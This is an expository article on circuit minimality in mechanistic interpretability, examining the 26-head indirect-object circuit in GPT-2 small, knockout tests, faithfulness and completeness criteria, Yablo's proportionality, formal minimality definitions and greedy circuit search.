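# Circuit minimality and unnecessary detail in explanations of neural networks

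## Circuits, knockouts and two kinds of unnecessary detail

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers identify as responsible for one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its outputs. A whole network trivially accounts for everything it does, so a circuit is useful only if it leaves out most of the network. Researchers therefore ask that a circuit be minimal, meaning that it contains nothing the behaviour does not need.

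A circuit explanation can contain unnecessary detail in two ways. It can include parts of the network that don't contribute to the behaviour, or it can include only parts that matter but describe them in more detail than the behaviour requires. The two are easy to confuse because both make the explanation longer.

### The network as a graph

Most current work on circuits concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model has a stack of layers between its input and output. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one feed-forward sublayer, which processes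 each position separately. Every head and feed-forward sublayer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, which all later parts of the network take as input.

This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. The components (also "nodes" or "units") are the parts that the analyst treats as single items, and an edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches another. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the usual graph of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that circuit researchers often use. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one feed-forward sublayer, for a total of 156 components. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an automated agent to prune such graphs, counts roughly 32,000 edges. There are so many partly because all components add to the same stream,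 so a sublayer in layer 2 has an edge to one in layer 5 even though no direct step of computation joins them. Each head also reads the stream through three inputs (query and key, which determine which positions the head attends to, and value, which determines what it passes on), and each input has its own edge from every earlier component.

This division is the analyst's choice. Rai and colleagues point out that a component can be a single neuron, a head or a whole layer. The analyst can also count the same head as a separate component at each position in the text. Grain is how finely the analyst divides the network before starting the analysis.

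A circuit is then a subset of the components or edges. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. They report that it makes up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, a figure that depends on their choice to count each head separately at each position.

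### Running a circuit alone

Researchers test whether 26 heads can perform the task by ablating, or knocking out, everything outside the circuit. They leave the network in place and replace each outside component's output with a value that carries no information about the task. Deleting these components would be a poor test, because the remaining heads still take their input from the residual stream, which the deleted components used to write to. Three kinds of replacement value are common.

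- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to whatever the component produced on one other input, for instance the same sentence with different names.

Wang and colleagues found that replacing a component's output with zero gave noisy results. They suggest that later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a constant, which would make zero an unusual signal. They instead replaced the output with its average (mean ablation) over sentences built like those of the task but with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. If a head's output encodes both that a name is present and which name it is, averaging removes only the name's identity.

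Edges can be knocked out individually in the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) lets the edges inside the circuit respond to the current input and fixes every edge outside it at its value on a corrupted input. One component can therefore send its current output to a second component and its output from the corrupted input to a third.

### Two measures of the difference

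Running the circuit alone produces new scores for the next word. Researchers commonly use two measures to compare these scores with the full model's.

The logit difference is the model's score, or logit, for the right answer minus its logit for the wrong one. If the model gives the right answer, "Mary", a logit of 15.0 and the wrong answer, "John", 12.9, the logit difference is 2.1, and the softmax makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John" ($e^{2.1} \approx 8$). Over 100,000 sentences of the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

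The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another. If the full model gives each word $w$ the probability $p(w)$ and the circuit gives it $q(w)$, the divergence is $\sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$. It is zero when the two agree on every word and grows as they differ more. Suppose the full model puts 80% on "Mary", 10% on "John" and 10% on all other words together, and the circuit run alone gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The sum is $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}$, or about 0.09.

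The two measures can disagree, as a second imaginary circuit makes plain:

| | "Mary" | "John" | Other words | Logit difference | KL divergence from full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 80% | 10% | 10% | 2.1 | 0 |
| Circuit A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Circuit B | 40% | 5% | 55% | 2.1 | 0.45 |

By logit difference, circuit B matches the model perfectly, since "Mary" is still eight times as probable as "John". By KL divergence it is much worse than the other circuit, because more than half of its probability has moved to words other than the two names. The right metric depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Rai and colleagues generally recommend logit difference because it cancels out components that raise both names alike. That suits an explanation of why the model chooses Mary over John, but not of why it expects a name at all. The distinction matters for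 GPT-2 small, which gives the right name an average probability of only 49% on the indirect-object task.

### What researchers ask of a circuit

Wang and colleagues made three demands of their circuit, and later work has largely kept the names.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Their 26 heads, with all other heads knocked out, reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. (They left the feed-forward sublayers running throughout.)

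A circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after an experimenter knocks out the same components in both. Wang and colleagues use a toy model to show why faithfulness is not enough. The model has two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, and either one is sufficient for the right answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but misdescribes the model. Knocking out that sub-circuit in both reveals the omission, because the circuit then has nothing left while the model still answers correctly. Some later papers use the same word for a simpler check. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) counts a circuit as complete if knocking it out, while leaving everything else running, does as much damage as knocking out the entire model. A circuit with only one of the two parallel sub-circuits fails this check too, because the other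 still produces the right answer.

Finally, minimality requires that a circuit contain no component irrelevant to the task. Faithfulness and completeness are not enough alone, because the whole model satisfies both perfectly. Testing minimality by removing one component at a time can make a relevant component look irrelevant. In the toy model, removing part of one twin doesn't change performance while the other twin is intact. The formal test of Wang and colleagues therefore removes a chosen set of other components first.

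### Idle components and needless fine grain

A standard example from the philosophy of causation helps clarify the word "irrelevant" in that last demand. Stephen Yablo introduced the example in a 1992 article on mental causation. Sophie, a pigeon, has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows her a scarlet chip, and she pecks. Did she peck because the chip was red, or because it was scarlet?

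Both answers mention something true of the chip, and both correctly imply that she would not have pecked at a blue one. As *Fifty Shades of Red. Proportionality, Causality, and Philosophy of Life* (2022) explains, they differ over a maroon chip. "Because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would not have pecked at it, while "because it was red" correctly suggests that she would have. "Because it had a colour" is too general, since it wrongly suggests that she would have pecked at a blue chip.

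The chip's being scarlet was causally relevant to the pecking, and this matters for circuits. McDonald makes the point precise in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* by treating the chip's colour as a variable we can intervene on. One variable has the values red and not-red, and a second has a value for every shade, such as taupe, scarlet, cyan and mauve. Both are causally relevant to the pecking, since changing the chip from taupe to scarlet makes Sophie peck just as changing it from not-red to red does. But every change in the first variable changes whether Sophie pecks, while only some changes in the second do. Changing the chip from taupe to cyan makes no difference, and neither does changing it from scarlet to maroon.

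Sophie pecks at red things whatever their shape, so changing only the chip's shape never makes her start or stop pecking. An explanation of her pecking can therefore leave shape out. The exact shade is also unnecessary, but without the chip's colour her pecking would be unexplained, so the explanation should keep the colour and describe it more coarsely, as red.

Proportionality is the name for what "red" has and "scarlet" lacks: the requirement that a cause be described with neither more nor less detail than makes a difference to the effect. Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, states it as a pair of conditions. The effect must require the cause, so that nothing less would have done, and the cause must be enough for the effect, so that nothing more was needed. "Scarlet" fails the first condition, because a chip that was red without being scarlet would have drawn the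 same peck. "Coloured" fails the second. (Philosophers dispute whether a disproportionate claim is false or only a poorer explanation.)

Yablo also separates two ways in which a whole can exceed its parts. A war is larger than one of its battles, while guzzling hemlock is stronger than drinking it, because it is the same act with a further condition attached. An explanation that includes the chip's shape, or a head that does nothing, is too large. An explanation that cites the chip's being scarlet includes the right feature but describes it too specifically. *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the philosophical literature, notes that the debate deals mainly with causes that differ in how much of what happens in a given region they include, and much less with causes that differ in the size of the region.

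The same contrast can arise inside a network. Suppose that three heads raise the score of "Mary" over "John" by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, that their contributions add up in the residual stream, and that a fourth head contributes nothing. The fourth head is an idle component, meaning that it makes no difference to the behaviour, so a circuit that includes it is too big. The other three are not idle, because knocking out any one of them lowers the logit difference. Yet the model's answer depends only on their total of 3.0, and the model would favour "Mary" by the same amount if each head contributed 1.0. The three separate figures are therefore needless fine grain in an explanation of that answer, meaning unnecessary detail about components that do matter.

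The figures might be essential for another purpose. For example, an engineer who plans to remove the first head needs to know that it supplies half the total. Whether a detail is unnecessary depends on what one wants to explain and which alternatives are possible. McDonald imagines a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. For those chips, "scarlet rather than cyan" is the right level of detail because the factory makes no maroon chips. In circuit work, the researcher determines the alternatives by choosing the task and replacement inputs before testing any component.

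Wang and colleagues describe the indirect-object behaviour at two levels, as a circuit of 26 heads and as a three-step procedure that finds the names in the sentence, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Even if every one of the 26 heads matters, the list of heads may be more specific than some purposes require, making it the "scarlet" answer and the procedure the "red" one.

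Researchers describe several tools as measuring or enforcing minimality. Some knock out a circuit's components and look for a change in behaviour. Others count components or edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures minimality as the fraction of the model's edges that the circuit keeps, and Rai and colleagues note that minimality is also called sparsity. Automated searches often include a sparsity penalty for each component or edge kept. All of these tools penalise detail, but do they penalise components that do nothing, or components described more finely than the explanation needs?

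## The minimality test in the indirect-object study

Wang and colleagues introduced the knockout test for minimality along with their indirect-object circuit and published the result for each of the circuit's 26 heads. Readers can work out from these results what a head must do to pass.

They built the task from 15 sentence templates, filled with first names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. To find the heads that matter, they worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. For each head, they replaced what it sends directly to the final scores with what it would send on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference changed. After finding the heads that write the answer, they used the same method to find the heads that feed those, and so on back to the earliest layers.

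### Twenty-six heads in seven classes

The heads fall into seven classes. The roles below refer to the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
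| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copied information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the name movers' job if those are knocked out |

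Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident when they knocked out all three name movers to check for copies they might have missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before were now writing the answer. The cause is unclear, but they suspect dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so favors networks that still work without them. They kept the eight of these heads that belonged to no other class and had a direct effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary.

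The backup heads make up almost a third of the circuit but do little while the network runs undisturbed. Whether they are part of the explanation or unnecessary detail depends on how one defines the criteria.

### The three criteria as formulas

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference over the task's sentences when the circuit $C$ runs normally and mean ablation knocks out every head outside it. For the full model $M$, $F(M) = 3.56$. Let $C \setminus K$ be the circuit with the heads in $K$ also knocked out.

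A circuit is faithful if the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For the 26 heads, the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56. Because $F$ is an average, sentences where the circuit's logit difference is higher than the model's can offset sentences where it is lower. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, re-ran the circuit and compared it with the model sentence by sentence. The circuit's logit difference was higher 24% of the time, so some offsetting occurs.

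Completeness requires the gap

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. Minimality requires that for every head $v$ in the circuit there be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which the minimality score

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is high. In words, the experimenter first knocks out the heads in $K$, then knocks out $v$ too, and the score is the change that $v$ makes at that point.

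A numerical version of Wang and colleagues' toy model, in which an OR combines the results of two parallel sub-circuits, illustrates the purpose of $K$. Suppose, for illustration, that each sub-circuit consists of two heads in series, $a$ feeding $b$ and $c$ feeding $d$, and that the logit difference is 3 if at least one pair is whole and 0 otherwise. In the circuit of all four heads, each head scores 0 with $K$ empty. If the experimenter knocks out $c$ and $d$ first, removing $a$ takes the logit difference from 3 to 0, so $a$ scores 3, and by symmetry so do the other heads.

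The circuit made of $a$ and $b$ alone also passes, this time with $K$ empty. So two perfectly faithful circuits meet the minimality criterion, one twice the size of the other, and only the larger one is complete. If we add a fifth head that never affects the output, it scores 0 for every $K$, so it fails.

### The scores of individual heads

An appendix to the study lists, for each of the 26 heads, the set $K$ and the logit difference before and after the head is removed. The table below shows some of these rows. Heads are named by layer and then by number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The last two columns, calculated from the listed values, give the score and its share of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

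| Head | Class | Already knocked out ($K$) | Before | After | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 37% |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | 0.94 | 26% |
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 5.8 | Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | 0.24 | 7% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 0.20 | 6% |
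| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 1% |

Head 0.1 has the highest score of the 26, and its result is the kind the test was designed to produce. With the other two duplicate token heads removed, the circuit still favours the right name by 1.90. Removing 0.1 as well reduces this to 0.60.

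Removing head 10.7 makes the circuit better at the task. The circuit's logit difference rises from 3.13 to 4.07, higher than the full model's. This is expected of a head that lowers the logit of the correct name.

The row for head 9.6 is harder to interpret. In path patching, it was one of the three heads that most raised the right name's score, but removing it after 9.9 and 10.0 raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Later heads may be compensating. Wang and colleagues found that with all three name movers gone, the negative heads reduce the logit difference less, and one of them, 10.7, starts to increase it. A head's score in this test therefore includes the rest of the circuit's response to its removal.

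Heads 9.0 and 11.9 pass the minimality test by changing the logit difference by 0.04. It is hard to know how reliable such a small effect is, because the paper's figures don't quite agree with one another. The row for head 9.9 starts from the intact circuit, since $K$ is empty, so its starting value should be $F(C)$. That value is 3.10 according to the faithfulness figures (3.56 minus 0.46) but 2.62 in the table. The paper doesn't explain this difference of 0.48, which is twelve times the effect of 9.0 and 11.9. Perhaps the two experiments used different samples of sentences, or averages from different reference sentences. The before and after values in one row may well come from the same run, which would make them comparable with each other, but the table has no error bars.

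### What a pass establishes

Completeness has to hold for every set $K$, while minimality needs only one suitable $K$ for each head. Searching through possible sets therefore works against the circuit when testing completeness and in its favour when testing minimality. Wang and colleagues looked for failures of completeness, first with random subsets and whole classes of heads, for which the gaps between circuit and model were small, and then with sets built greedily, one head at a time. The greedy search found sets with gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their strictest test. For minimality, they could choose each head's set from about 33 million, since there are 25 other heads.

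For most heads, the set was the rest of the head's own class, a natural choice. Some cases took more care, as reported in the study. Induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 pass after the two negative heads are removed, which raises the starting logit difference to 4.07 and leaves more room for a drop. Six of the backup heads seem to have been removed one after another, starting from a logit difference of 2.11 without the name movers and ending at 0.81, with each head scored by the size of the change at its own step. The total drop of 1.30 is the same in any order, but each head's share may depend on the order. Only one of the 26 rows, the one for 9.9, shows the effect of removing a head from an otherwise intact circuit.

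This meets the criterion, which requires only that some set of knockouts exist, and the paper gives one for every head. But passing is a weak result, because it shows only that the head makes a difference under at least one combination of knockouts, which may never arise when the model runs normally.

The direction of the difference doesn't count either, because the score is an absolute value. The paper's prose is stricter than its formula here, since it describes the test as showing that a head can "significantly recover" performance. Three of the 26 heads (9.6, 10.7 and 11.10) do the opposite in the rows that stand as evidence for them. For the two negative heads this seems right to me as a matter of explanation—

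the model's logit difference is 3.56 and not something higher partly because of them, so an account of the model's behaviour that left them out would be wrong about why the number is what it is. They are relevant without being needed for the right answer. The row for 9.6 supports the head's place in the circuit less well, because the claim about 9.6 is that it helps.

The remaining choice is the threshold for passing. The definition requires only a "high" score, and in the results section every head has an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The two lowest scores are 1.1%. With the same sets $K$, 24 of the 26 heads would pass at a threshold of 2%, and 21 would pass at 5%. The five that fail at 5% are all backup heads, though some of them might pass with a different $K$.

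Shi and colleagues object that the test has no reference point for deciding whether a score is significant. To provide one, they add a random path to the circuit, assuming it does nothing useful, and measure how much the output changes when they remove one of the added edges. They repeat this 10,000 times, then test whether removing one of the circuit's original edges changes the output more. By this standard the indirect-object circuit is not minimal, and they could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect on its faithfulness. However, they remove each edge from the otherwise intact circuit, without first removing a set $K$. Removing edges that serve the backup heads should have little effect under those conditions, so the result partly reflects a disagreement about which edges count as unnecessary.

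Whatever the threshold, the test can only detect heads that make little or no difference. It does not penalise dividing a circuit more finely than necessary. In the earlier example, where only the total of three heads decides the answer, all three pass with $K$ empty. The two halves of a single head would also pass if an analyst counted them separately.

### Thirteen heads or twenty-six

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit, which they call naive. It contains the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two of the induction heads and two of the duplicate token heads, for a total of 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit. They call the two comparable, but the smaller circuit is better on this measure.

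The appendix suggests why. The heads missing from the smaller circuit are mostly the eight backup heads, which do little while the name movers are working, and the two negative heads, which lower the score. Removing the negative heads raises the full circuit's score from 2.62 to 4.07. Leaving them out brings the circuit closer to the model's 3.56, although the model itself contains and uses them.

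If a circuit only had to be faithful and small, the 13-head naive circuit would be better than the 26-head one. The other 13 heads are included for completeness. When the experimenters knock out random sets of heads, or a whole class of heads, the full model performs much better than the naive circuit. The model has backup heads that take over when the name movers are lost, and the naive circuit has none. The 26-head circuit matches the model closely under these knockouts. But when the greedy search chooses the knockouts, the two circuits do about equally badly, so the additional heads improve completeness only partially.

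The conflict between completeness and small size is general. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse it for edges by sorting a component's incoming connections into three kinds. In an AND gate the component needs all of its inputs, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate the inputs sum. The smallest fully faithful set of edges contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate, since one input keeps an OR working. For completeness they use the simpler check of whether removing the circuit breaks the behaviour. The smallest set that passes this check contains every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one from each AND gate, since losing one input breaks an AND. Which circuit is smallest therefore depends on the criterion it must satisfy.

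Wang and colleagues write that the exact choice of backup heads does not significantly change the circuit's behaviour, yet all eight heads they list pass the minimality test. If the choice makes little difference, the explanation needs some heads that can take over from the name movers, but not these eight in particular. The heads matter as a group, but the list describes the group more finely than the behaviour requires, much as "scarlet" describes the colour of Sophie's chip more finely than an explanation of her pecking requires.

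### The test in later studies

The indirect-object circuit remains in use. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which examines whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes, starts from the published head groups and searches for components to add. Its score penalises large additions but not the size of the original 26-head circuit, and its pruning step can remove only added components.

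The minimality test has not lasted as well as the circuit. Several later studies keep the name, or the three-part scheme, but replace the search over $K$ with something simpler. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, credit Wang and colleagues with the criterion but restate it as requiring the circuit to be as small as possible, which they measure by the share of weights and edges that remain. Chen and colleagues also use the share of edges kept, as does *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. This changes the criterion, because a share of edges describes the whole circuit and doesn't show whether any particular component is idle. By that measure the 13-head circuit is more minimal than the 26-head one, whereas a larger circuit can pass the original test just as a smaller one can.

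van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, do test individual components. They study a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding an equation that fits a set of data, and look for the circuits that produce operators such as sine or addition. They remove each component of a circuit on its own, with no set $K$ removed beforehand, and the circuit counts as minimal if each removal leaves performance at least 0.1 below that of the full model. Because 0.1 is also the largest loss they allow a faithful circuit, the test amounts to checking that every removal makes the circuit unfaithful. The comparison is with the full model, not with the intact circuit, which has an odd consequence. If a circuit is already 0.09 short, a component can pass by contributing 0.01. They report that 13 of their 28 circuits satisfy all three criteria, but they leave minimality out of the results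 table on the ground that their search procedure enforces it.

Without $K$, the test also rejects redundant components that it would otherwise accept. In the OR example, no circuit can satisfy all three criteria in this simplified form. To be faithful, a circuit must contain a whole pair, say $a$ and $b$. To be complete, it must also contain $c$ or $d$, so that removing the circuit breaks both pairs. But then $c$ or $d$ can be removed without any loss, so the circuit isn't minimal. The set $K$ gives the experimenter a lot of freedom, but it also allows a circuit with backups to count as both complete and minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines *local* minimality as the requirement that removing any single component break the circuit, which also rules out backups.

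Gao and Gao (2026) take a different approach in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, where they study how models with three to four billion parameters learn a labelling task from examples in the prompt. They measure performance by the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one. In one of the models, Qwen3-4B, knocking out any single head lowers the margin by at most 0.14. They note that Wang and colleagues' criterion is weaker, since a head can count as necessary once others are gone, and that they have not run that conditional test. Instead they test groups. Knocking out 20 "reader" heads, which copy labels from the matching examples, lowers the margin by 0.74, while knocking out random heads from the same layers changes it by 0.02. Knocking out 24 "brake" heads, which push against the most recent label, raises it by 1.39, against 0.22 for random heads.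 These effects are much larger than the 0.04 that admits a backup head to the indirect-object circuit, and the random heads provide a baseline for judging their size. But the results are evidence about each group as a whole, and a reader head that did nothing could be among the 20 without affecting the result.

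## Stricter definitions of a minimal circuit

Whether a circuit counts as minimal can depend on whether heads are removed one at a time or in groups, so a definition of minimality has to specify which removals to consider. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives four definitions of increasing strictness, the second of which is local minimality.

All four definitions assume that the researcher has already set a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness, such as requiring the circuit's KL divergence from the full model to stay below some threshold.

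### Four definitions and one example

A circuit is

- *quasi-minimal* if it is faithful and contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful,
- *locally minimal* if it is faithful and removing any single component makes it unfaithful,
- *subset-minimal* if it is faithful and no smaller circuit inside it is faithful,
- *cardinally minimal* if it is faithful and no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

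Quasi-minimality comes from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. The other three definitions follow conventions in optimization.

A toy network shows how the four definitions differ. It takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines the outputs of six components by exclusive or (XOR, written $\oplus$), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. XORing a bit with itself gives 0, and XORing it with 0 leaves it unchanged.

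| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ each |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ each |
| $v_6$ | $x_2 \oplus x_2$, which is always 0 |

Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the whole network outputs $x_2$. A circuit is the XOR of some of the six components, and it is faithful if it outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Circuit | Strictest definition it meets | Why |
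|---|---|---|
| All six | Quasi-minimal | Removing $v_1$ breaks it, but removing $v_6$ doesn't |
| $v_1$ to $v_5$ | Locally minimal | Any single removal breaks it, but $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Locally minimal | Any single removal breaks it, but $v_1$ alone is faithful |
| $v_2, v_4$ | Subset-minimal | $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and neither works alone |
| $v_1$ | Cardinally minimal | It outputs $x_2$, and no circuit is smaller |

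The second row differs from the paper, which gives $v_1$ to $v_5$ as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. It argues that combinations of $v_2$ to $v_5$ can be removed without changing the output. That is true of cancelling pairs, but removing $v_2$ alone changes the output to $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and removing $v_4$ alone changes it to $x_1$. The full network is the circuit that is only quasi-minimal, because it contains the idle component $v_6$.

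Of the 64 subsets of the six components, 16 are faithful. All 16, including the full network, are quasi-minimal, while 8 are locally minimal, 5 are subset-minimal and 1 is cardinally minimal. Local minimality excludes every circuit that contains $v_6$, and subset-minimality also excludes circuits with pairs of components that cancel.

The last step, to cardinal minimality, differs from the earlier ones because it chooses among circuits that already have no unnecessary parts. The five subset-minimal circuits are $v_1$ alone and the four pairs that take one of $v_2, v_3$ and one of $v_4, v_5$. Cardinal minimality selects $v_1$ only because it is smaller, although each pair computes $x_2$ by a different route that is just as much a part of the network.

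### How the indirect-object test compares

The test of Wang and colleagues doesn't fit anywhere on this scale. A locally minimal circuit passes it with the set $K$ empty for every component, as long as the loss of faithfulness counts as a high score. The four-head circuit in the OR example also passes, but it isn't locally minimal or even quasi-minimal, since one pair still works after any single removal. The full XOR network is quasi-minimal but fails the test, because $v_6$ scores 0 whatever else the experimenter removes.

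The test is therefore weaker than local minimality, and neither stronger nor weaker than quasi-minimality. It is meant to accept components that matter only when others are missing, whereas every definition on the scale starts from the intact circuit.

By the published figures, the 26-head circuit ranks low on the scale. The 13-head naive circuit is a subset of it and has a smaller faithfulness gap (0.1 compared with 0.46). At any tolerance where the 26-head circuit counts as faithful, the 13-head circuit does too, so the larger circuit is never subset-minimal.

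### Greedy search and where it stops

Most automated methods look for a small circuit by some form of greedy search. The simplest version starts from the whole network and goes through the components in a fixed order, usually from the last layer to the first. It permanently removes a component if the current circuit would still be faithful without it, and otherwise keeps it. One pass over $n$ components takes $n$ faithfulness checks.

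A single pass may not reach a locally minimal circuit, because a removal late in the pass can make an earlier component dispensable. Suppose component $A$ raises the score of the right answer by 0.6, $B$ lowers it by 0.4, and the tolerance is 0.5. The search tests $A$ first and keeps it, because removing it would lower the score by 0.6. It then removes $B$, which raises the score by 0.4. Removing $A$ as well would now leave the score only 0.2 below its original value, but the search doesn't test $A$ again. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit and takes up to about $n^2/2$ checks.

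Repeating the search doesn't help if $B$ lowers the score by the same 0.6. Removing either component alone then shifts the score by 0.6, while removing both leaves it unchanged. The search keeps both because it only considers one component at a time. In the XOR network, it removes $v_6$ and keeps $v_1$ to $v_5$, whatever order it considers them in, although $v_1$ alone would be enough.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that greedy search can keep any number of unnecessary units. For inputs between 0 and 1, its example network outputs $x$ plus any number of pairs $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x)$, where ReLU is a common function that replaces negative numbers with 0. Each pair sums to zero, but removing only one of its two units changes the output. With 50 pairs, greedy search therefore keeps all 101 hidden units when one is enough. The name movers and negative name movers in the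 indirect-object circuit cancel in a similar but less exact way.

### When adding components never breaks a circuit

Monotonicity rules out such traps. A standard of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This fails in the XOR network, where $v_1$ is faithful and $v_1, v_2$ is not. It also fails in the indirect-object task. At a tolerance of 0.2, for example, the 13-head circuit is faithful, but the 26-head circuit that contains it is not. Shi and colleagues removed edges from the 26-head circuit one after another and found that its faithfulness rose and fell. They cite the negative heads as an example of the mechanisms involved.

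If faithfulness is monotonic, one greedy pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose instead that the search ends at $C$ but a smaller circuit $C'$ inside $C$ is also faithful. Pick a component $c$ that is in $C$ but not in $C'$. The search kept $c$ because removing it would have made the circuit at that point unfaithful. But that circuit contained all of $C$, so without $c$ it still contained all of $C'$ and was faithful by monotonicity, which is a contradiction.

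In a pass-or-fail version of the indirect-object test, a component $v$ passes if, for some set $K$, the circuit is faithful without $K$ but unfaithful once $v$ is removed too. Under monotonicity, a component passes exactly when it belongs to at least one subset-minimal circuit. If removing $v$ after $K$ breaks the circuit, every subset-minimal circuit among the components left after removing $K$ must contain $v$, since otherwise it would survive the removal of $v$ and, by monotonicity, the remaining components would still be faithful. Conversely, if $v$ belongs to a subset-minimal circuit, it passes when $K$ is everything outside that circuit. The test therefore accepts every component that appears in any minimal circuit, while subset-minimality selects one such circuit. In the OR example, the test accepts all four components, while a subset-minimal circuit contains only two. Real faithfulness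 measures are often not monotonic, so this is only a rough guide for GPT-2 small, but it does suggest why a list of components that pass the test can be twice as long as a list that is enough for a faithful circuit.

A stricter definition can make faithfulness monotonic. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance of the model's for every input in some range, while the components outside the circuit take any values they could produce on inputs from a range at least as wide. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces a range of possible values with the one it actually produces, so the worst-case error cannot increase.

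The proof also assumes that if the network can produce one set of values in some components and another set in others, a single input can produce both. This is a strong assumption. The ReLU network violates it because the two halves of a pair always have the same value, so no input gives one of them 0.2 and the other 0.7. Monotonicity fails in this network. The unit that outputs $x$ is faithful alone, since the pair cancels whatever value its halves share. Adding one half to the circuit fixes that half at its value on the current input, while the other half takes its value from a different input, so they no longer cancel. The proof gives a sufficient condition, and the paper's experiments don't test whether the trained networks meet it.

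### Blocking sets and a lower bound on size

Even with monotonicity, greedy search can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose component $e$ can produce the behaviour alone, and so can $a$ and $b$ together. If the search tests $e$ first, it removes $e$, because $a$ and $b$ still produce the behaviour. It ends with a subset-minimal circuit of two components when one would be enough.

Blocking sets can be used to bound how much smaller a circuit could be. Under monotonicity, a blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full network makes it unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. Otherwise, the network would still contain that circuit after the blocking set was removed, and so would still be faithful by monotonicity.

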